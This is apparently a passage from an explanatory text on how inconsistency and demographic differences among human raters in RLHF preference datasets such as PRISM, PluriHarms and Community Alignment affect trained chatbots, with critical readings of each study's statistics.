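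Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as ones where the rater had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot. For instance, one rater gave a score of 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. Four more cases looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

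These cases show that some scores are unreliable, but not how many, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The broader count, 136 conflicts among 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, is less convincing because only 65 of the conflicts involved essentially the same reply. A rater may reasonably give different scores to different replies.

Most raters in PluriHarms were fairly consistent when a prompt was reworded, but a substantial minority weren't. Across three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, someone rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

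#### The labels that flipped

The paper's most striking figure is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The test did not involve asking anyone the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used three AI models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept the themes on which all three models agreed. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

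inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random selection of the same rater's scores.

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group, the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole group, 17 prompts changed label when the raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the two counts together would be 18.6% of about 150.

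The measure can also make discerning raters look inconsistent. Three prompts about self-harm might include a student's question about statistics, an ambiguous request, and a request for instructions. A rater who scores them 10, 50 and 95 may be paying closer attention than one who scores them 90, 95 and 100, but will look less consistent if the two vary equally across other themes. That could help explain why the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing that half might remove careless raters or people who distinguish between mild and serious cases.

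Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had tried something similar with summaries and found that leaving out labelers with poor agreement did not help.

The study still weakens the claim that disagreement is mostly a matter of taste. If people sometimes contradict themselves about identical content, part of the disagreement between people must come from the same inconsistency. This inconsistency is probably worst in judgments about values and harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

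### Tired raters and forced choices

Errors may also fail to cancel out because many raters make the same one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress could cause such shared errors. A rater who has spent weeks reading distressing material might come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. The same rater might choose the warm reply to the panicking presenter at the end of a bad month and the blunt one after a holiday.

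Suppose raters are evenly divided in normal conditions, 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the warm reply by 15 percentage points. The warm reply then wins

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

of comparisons, and the reward model puts it ahead by ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions won't reduce that gap. If the effects of mood pointed in different directions and balanced out, they would fade as the dataset grew.

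Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations and collected no data from raters. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers see violent and abusive material. They propose auditing finished models for unusually comforting replies, but recognise that such replies could have other causes. Testing the idea directly would require each rater's judgments over time and a record of what they had been reading and for how long. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in preference data.

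The rating form can also create disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three AI-written replies to a prompt was acceptable. Participants could accept all three or none. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and in 70% of cases a participant accepted more than one reply. If those people had been forced to choose one reply, some would have chosen differently and appeared to disagree, even though they accepted both replies.

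Chua and colleagues put more weight on their finding that, on 79% of prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. They argue that picking one winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural viewpoints. For example, a Malaysian asked about independence might mean 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

But the 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted replies, which they did 65% of the time overall. If each acceptance had been independent and random at that rate, at least two of three people would have accepted a given reply 72% of the time, and at least two of the three replies would have met that threshold on about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons make random clicking unlikely, and some describe recognisably local points of view. Still, the study measured tolerance for several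 answers. It did not test whether acceptance varied by ethnicity, region or language, and its sample was too small to do so. The authors interpret the tolerance as a result of cultural differences, and they propose training models on sets of acceptable answers but haven't tried it.

### Telling the cases apart

A developer or a class can separate these causes with three checks. The most informative is to show some raters the same pair again after enough other work that they are unlikely to remember it. Let B be the share of pairs on which two different raters agree, and R the share on which raters agree with their own earlier choice. If raters' choices on the two occasions are otherwise independent, then

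share of disagreement due to stable differences = (R − B) / (1 − B).

Suppose different raters agree 73% of the time, as in OpenAI's early projects, and people repeat their own choices 85% of the time. The share is 0.12 / 0.27, or 44%, and the rest is wavering. If people agreed with themselves no more often than with others, the disagreement would all be wavering, and if they never changed their minds, it would all be stable. (The 85% is invented. Raters who remember their first answers will push R up.)

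A stable difference between raters may come from how they read the instructions rather than from their values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will then give consistent ratings. The next check is therefore to rewrite anything ambiguous in the prompt and instructions and ask new raters. If the user had said that the pretend database should respond only with a command prompt, most of the split over that request ought to disappear. If raters still disagree about length after reading the same definition of "helpful", taste becomes a better explanation.

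Finally, a developer can test whether raters' age, country, profession or experience predicts how they vote on pairs they did not help to select. A clear pattern is evidence against random error, although it may come from different readings of the instructions. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence that the disagreement is random, because raters who share a real preference, such as for short answers, may have nothing else in common.

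Public datasets permit only parts of this programme:

| Dataset | Repeating the question | Looking for ambiguity | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A few accidental repeats | Raters wrote their own prompts | Detailed profiles, but usually one score per reply |
| PluriHarms | Similar prompts only | Prompts can be compared | Backgrounds recorded and many ratings per prompt, but of harm, not of competing answers |
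| MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | No known repeats | Split pairs can be read | Individual profiles unconfirmed |
| HelpSteer3 | No known repeats | Raters gave short reasons | Only country shares, and filtering removed many dissenting votes |
| Community Alignment | No known repeats | Written explanations for 44% of judgments | At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets, but individual profiles are unconfirmed |

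Students can therefore use existing files to practise looking for ambiguity and, to a limited extent, to compare groups, but they need new judgments to measure how often raters contradict themselves. Adding repeated items at the start of a project is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On a job of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

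## Does the choice of raters change the trained model?

Replacing a company's raters with people of another age, country or political outlook would change its chatbot only if the new raters judged answers differently and that difference affected the trained model. Researchers have studied whether raters judge differently far more than whether those differences affect the model, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

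Differences between raters' judgments can disappear before training starts. Suppose women rate two replies 4 and 2 out of 5 for toxicity, and men rate them 3 and 1. Men find both replies less toxic than women do, but both groups find the second less toxic than the first. Their ratings produce the same comparison, so a reward model learns the same thing from either group. The choice of group changes what the model learns only if the groups rank the replies differently, or at least differ in how often they rank one above the other.

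### How much groups differ in their judgments

PRISM has the widest range of countries. Kirk and colleagues ranked its 21 chatbots by how often participants preferred one to another, using 6,669 conversations with 1,246 people. The ranking depended partly on where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied.

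Raters who write their own prompts also change what the data are about. In PRISM, older people asked about elections and travel more than younger people did, and participants in the US asked about abortion more often than those anywhere else. The choice of subject affected how the models ranked. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a panel choose one chatbot for everybody. They repeatedly drew a panel from the US participants, found the chatbot that its members rated highest on average, and checked how well other people liked it. Panels of 10 were more likely than panels of 100 to make a poor choice. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 men tended to choose worse for the whole sample, and panels of 100 white people chose slightly better for the whole sample but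 worse for participants who weren't white.

No chatbot was the majority choice. When the most popular one appeared alongside three others, US participants chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The panels chose between finished chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if each panel's ratings had been used to train one.

For a much larger survey in the Community Alignment project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues recruited about 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. Three replies expressed different values, for example a traditional or religious outlook, a secular one and a balance of the two. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply. Another set of prompts contrasted security with self-expression.

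In all five countries, many people leaned towards each end of both scales, which means that much of the disagreement was between people in the same country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

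That 41% probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. The main analysis excluded every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama reply, so it missed the times when people were happy with what a model normally writes. Individual scores are also noisy, because each person answered only about seven prompts per scale if the prompts were evenly divided between the two scales. Someone who chose at random between the three value-laden replies would score 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but any one such score would typically be off by about 0.15, so some people looked traditional or secular by chance.

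#### Small gaps on fairness

In the third study, *Whose Preferences? Differences in Fairness Preferences*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 crowdworkers about content moderation. Each worker saw 20 pairs of similar comments that mentioned different groups, such as an insult to Catholics and a similar insult to women, and judged whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. The researchers picked 1,500 pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on, so their data should contain more disagreement than a random selection.

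They reported the differences as odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of giving an answer by another group's odds. To make these easier to read, suppose half of the comparison group accepts unequal treatment of the two comments. The ratios then imply these shares:

| Group | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share accepting unequal treatment, if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 46% |
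| Political independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 45% |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 44% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 | 52%, not statistically significant |
| Men | Women | 1.01 | 50%, not statistically significant |

The significant gaps in the table are four to six percentage points, far smaller than the disagreement within any of the groups.

Lerner and colleagues also asked workers what the average American would say. Older workers were less likely than younger ones to accept unequal treatment themselves, but more likely to think that the average American would. A developer could therefore reverse a difference between groups by changing the question, even with the same raters.

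*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found hardly any difference between demographic groups of raters. In the study, 550 raters made about 23,000 judgments on which of two actions was preferable in a given situation. The rate at which raters chose the action displaying a particular trait was similar across all the demographic groups the researchers had data on. Similar averages can hide disagreement about individual situations, though, and the researchers recommend repeating the work with a wider range of cultures.

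### When different raters produce similar models

Even raters with opposite values may have little effect if the answers they see are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss, where some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, neither group's choices can teach it to mention faith.

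The researchers tested this by training two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on PRISM's prompts. They replaced human raters with an AI judge that always chose the reply closest to one value, such as tradition or self-expression. They tried four training methods, including DPO, and measured how often the trained model's replies matched the value better than the original model's.

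With ordinary candidate replies, the fine-tuned models won only about half the time, as they would by chance, even when the replies came from 21 different models. Win rates rose to around 70–90% when a single model was asked to write four replies representing diverse values. For everyday prompts, the same request raised the share of sets of replies that included a traditional one from 15% to 60%.

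The same AI judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the models may have learned its quirks. That would help explain the high win rates but not the failures with ordinary replies. A developer who hires more varied raters should therefore make sure the replies vary too.

Lerner and colleagues trained small classifiers, each on labels from one group of real people, then tested how well each classifier predicted every group's labels. The older data they added had gaps, so they used people's guesses about the average American instead of their personal opinions. Each score below is the average of the accuracies on the two possible labels, so random guessing would score 50%.

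| Trained on labels from | Tested on Democrats | Tested on independents | Tested on Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57.7% | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Independents | 57.5% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Republicans | 58.0% | 63.8% | 58.9% |

The scores in each column are nearly the same. If the classifiers had learned preferences distinctive to each group, the highest score in each column should belong to the classifier trained on that group. Independents were easier to predict than the other groups for every classifier.

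Classifiers trained on labels from workers of different sexes, races or age groups differed significantly in accuracy on a mixed test set. A classifier trained on white workers' labels predicted other workers' labels better than one trained on those workers' own labels (58.4% against 55.6% accuracy). This suggests that the quantity or consistency of the labels mattered more than whether the training and test labels came from the same group. All these classifiers were weak, so they could have missed real differences in preferences.

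A majority vote of the classifiers trained on separate groups raised accuracy for eight of the nine groups. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the vote helped by giving each group equal weight. But combining several classifiers often improves accuracy anyway, so a fair comparison would also combine several classifiers trained on random samples of everyone's labels.

### Training chatbots on one group's ratings

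Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot replies. Participants rated each reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 replies.

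All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile. The chatbot had no safety filter, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy, so the replies varied more than those of an ordinary commercial chatbot.

The ratings differed somewhat between groups. Men rated replies as less toxic than women did (odds ratio 0.82). If 50% of women's ratings reached a given level of toxicity, about 45% of men's would. Ali and colleagues write that men rated replies as 18% less toxic, but the 18% is a difference in odds. Black participants gave higher ratings than White participants for emotional awareness (odds ratio 1.44), and conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals (1.27). Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

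The researchers next turned the ratings into comparisons, with the better-rated reply marked "chosen", and used DPO to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Whenever they compared two groups of raters, both groups contributed the same number of ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1 and to assess whether each reply showed emotional awareness.

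| Ratings used for training | Result, pooled over seven models |
|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness 5.0 percentage points higher |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity 3.4 points lower on a scale of 100 |

All three differences were statistically significant and similar across the seven models. They were also specific to the quality the groups had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

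These results are the best evidence here that changing the raters can change a chatbot, but they may depend on who took part. All seven models learned from the same participants. If the women in the sample happened to be stricter than women in general, or to see worse replies, all seven models could have shifted in the same direction. The statistical test shows that the result holds across models, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold with another group of women. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings from each group.

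A useful control would be to split one group's ratings at random, train a model on each half and see how much the two models differ, but none of the four experiments did this. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, so no group had a single view for the models to learn.

Nobody in the study compared two replies directly, so some replies may have scored higher only because more lenient people rated them. That noise could have affected one group's data more than another's.

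The direction of the results is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini judged the trained models. Conservatives and Black participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Their ratings may have separated good replies from poor ones less clearly, or GPT-4o-mini may have scored emotional awareness more as liberals and White participants did. Asking members of each group to judge the trained models would help distinguish these explanations.

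### Did keeping disagreement help, or did more data?

Ali and colleagues claim that keeping disagreement in the data reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. They tried five ways of handling disagreement, using all the raters' toxicity ratings. The middle column shows what each method would do with a reply that three people rated 1, 3 and 5.

| Method | Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become | Reduction in toxicity |
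|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.242 |
| Average | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | One of the three at random, because they tie | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1, 3 or 5 | 0.146 |
| Require full agreement | Nothing, because the reply is dropped | 0.039 |

The 53% comes from dividing 0.242 by 0.158. But keeping every rating also produced about three times as much training data as using one label per reply (5,475 against 1,761). The extra data could have reduced toxicity further even if the disagreement contained no useful information.

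Averaging, like majority voting, leaves only one label per reply, so it helps to separate the two explanations. It achieved 85% of the improvement over majority voting, so the number of ratings probably isn't the main reason for the improvement.

However, averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3, so the good result for averaging weakens Ali and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement contains "meaningful signal". Averaging also works well when disagreement is mostly random error, because the errors partly cancel out.

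Majority voting was at a disadvantage in this experiment. With two raters, any disagreement is a tie, and with three raters and a five-point scale, all three can easily choose different ratings. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which may explain why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating. Majority voting might do better with ten raters per reply or a simple choice between two replies.

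A shortage of data is a simpler explanation for the poor result with full agreement. Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies, so this method left only about 260 to learn from. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether unanimous labels are better or worse than contested ones.

The experiment on rating scales has a similar problem. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by converting the original ratings. They removed neutral ratings from the two-point version, so its smaller reduction in toxicity may be partly due to having less data.

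### What finished chatbots can show

Stanford's CS336 uses two studies from 2023 to teach students that raters influence models. One of them, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues), compared the opinions of nine language models with those of the US public. Four of the models were trained only on internet text, and the other five were trained further to bring their output closer to what people want.

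This design can show which groups' opinions a model's answers resemble, but not whether different raters would have changed those answers, because the models also differed in size, developer and training data. Separating these causes would require training the same model twice, with different raters.

The other study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023), concerns a bias that many raters share. It found that people preferred more assertive answers and that their overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. It also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. If most people have this bias, replacing one group of raters with another won't remove it, but better instructions or fact-checking might.

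Newer work also suggests that raters are only one influence among several. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) measured which demographic groups' content moderation judgments were closest to those of language models. It found that the mismatch with some groups persisted across models and tasks, although on one dataset the closest groups varied by model. A pattern shared across models could come from the internet text that developers train on, the moderation tasks, or developers hiring similar raters.

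In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) think that internet text probably shapes a model's values even more than preference data does. They also cite a survey showing that major developers almost completely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training after 2022, so outsiders can't check whether models with similar opinions had similar raters.

### How large the effect is

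Ali and colleagues' toxicity results allow a rough comparison between the choice of raters and other decisions. All figures below use the same 0-to-1 scale. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another.

| Decision | Comparison | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
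| Combining ratings | Average or majority vote | 0.071 |
| Combining ratings | Every rating or majority vote | 0.084 |
| What raters judge | Toxicity or emotional awareness | 0.097 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO, with both qualities as goals | 0.139 |

Changing the raters had the smallest effect on the model's toxicity. Changing the quality that people rated made almost three times as much difference as replacing men with women. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on men's ratings and training on women's.

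The ranking is only approximate. Some of the other decisions also changed the amount of training data, while the comparison between women and men used equal amounts. GRPO was tested in only one setup, so DPO's advantage might be smaller in other projects. Women and men also agreed on a lot, so groups with more strongly opposed views on gender might have produced a larger gap.

The effect was larger in the experiment with opposite values. When the replies differed in their values, training on the choices of an AI judge that considered only one value could produce models that beat the original around 70–90% of the time. Real raters also care about accuracy, length and tone, and people in the same group often disagree, so replacing one group with another should normally change a model less.
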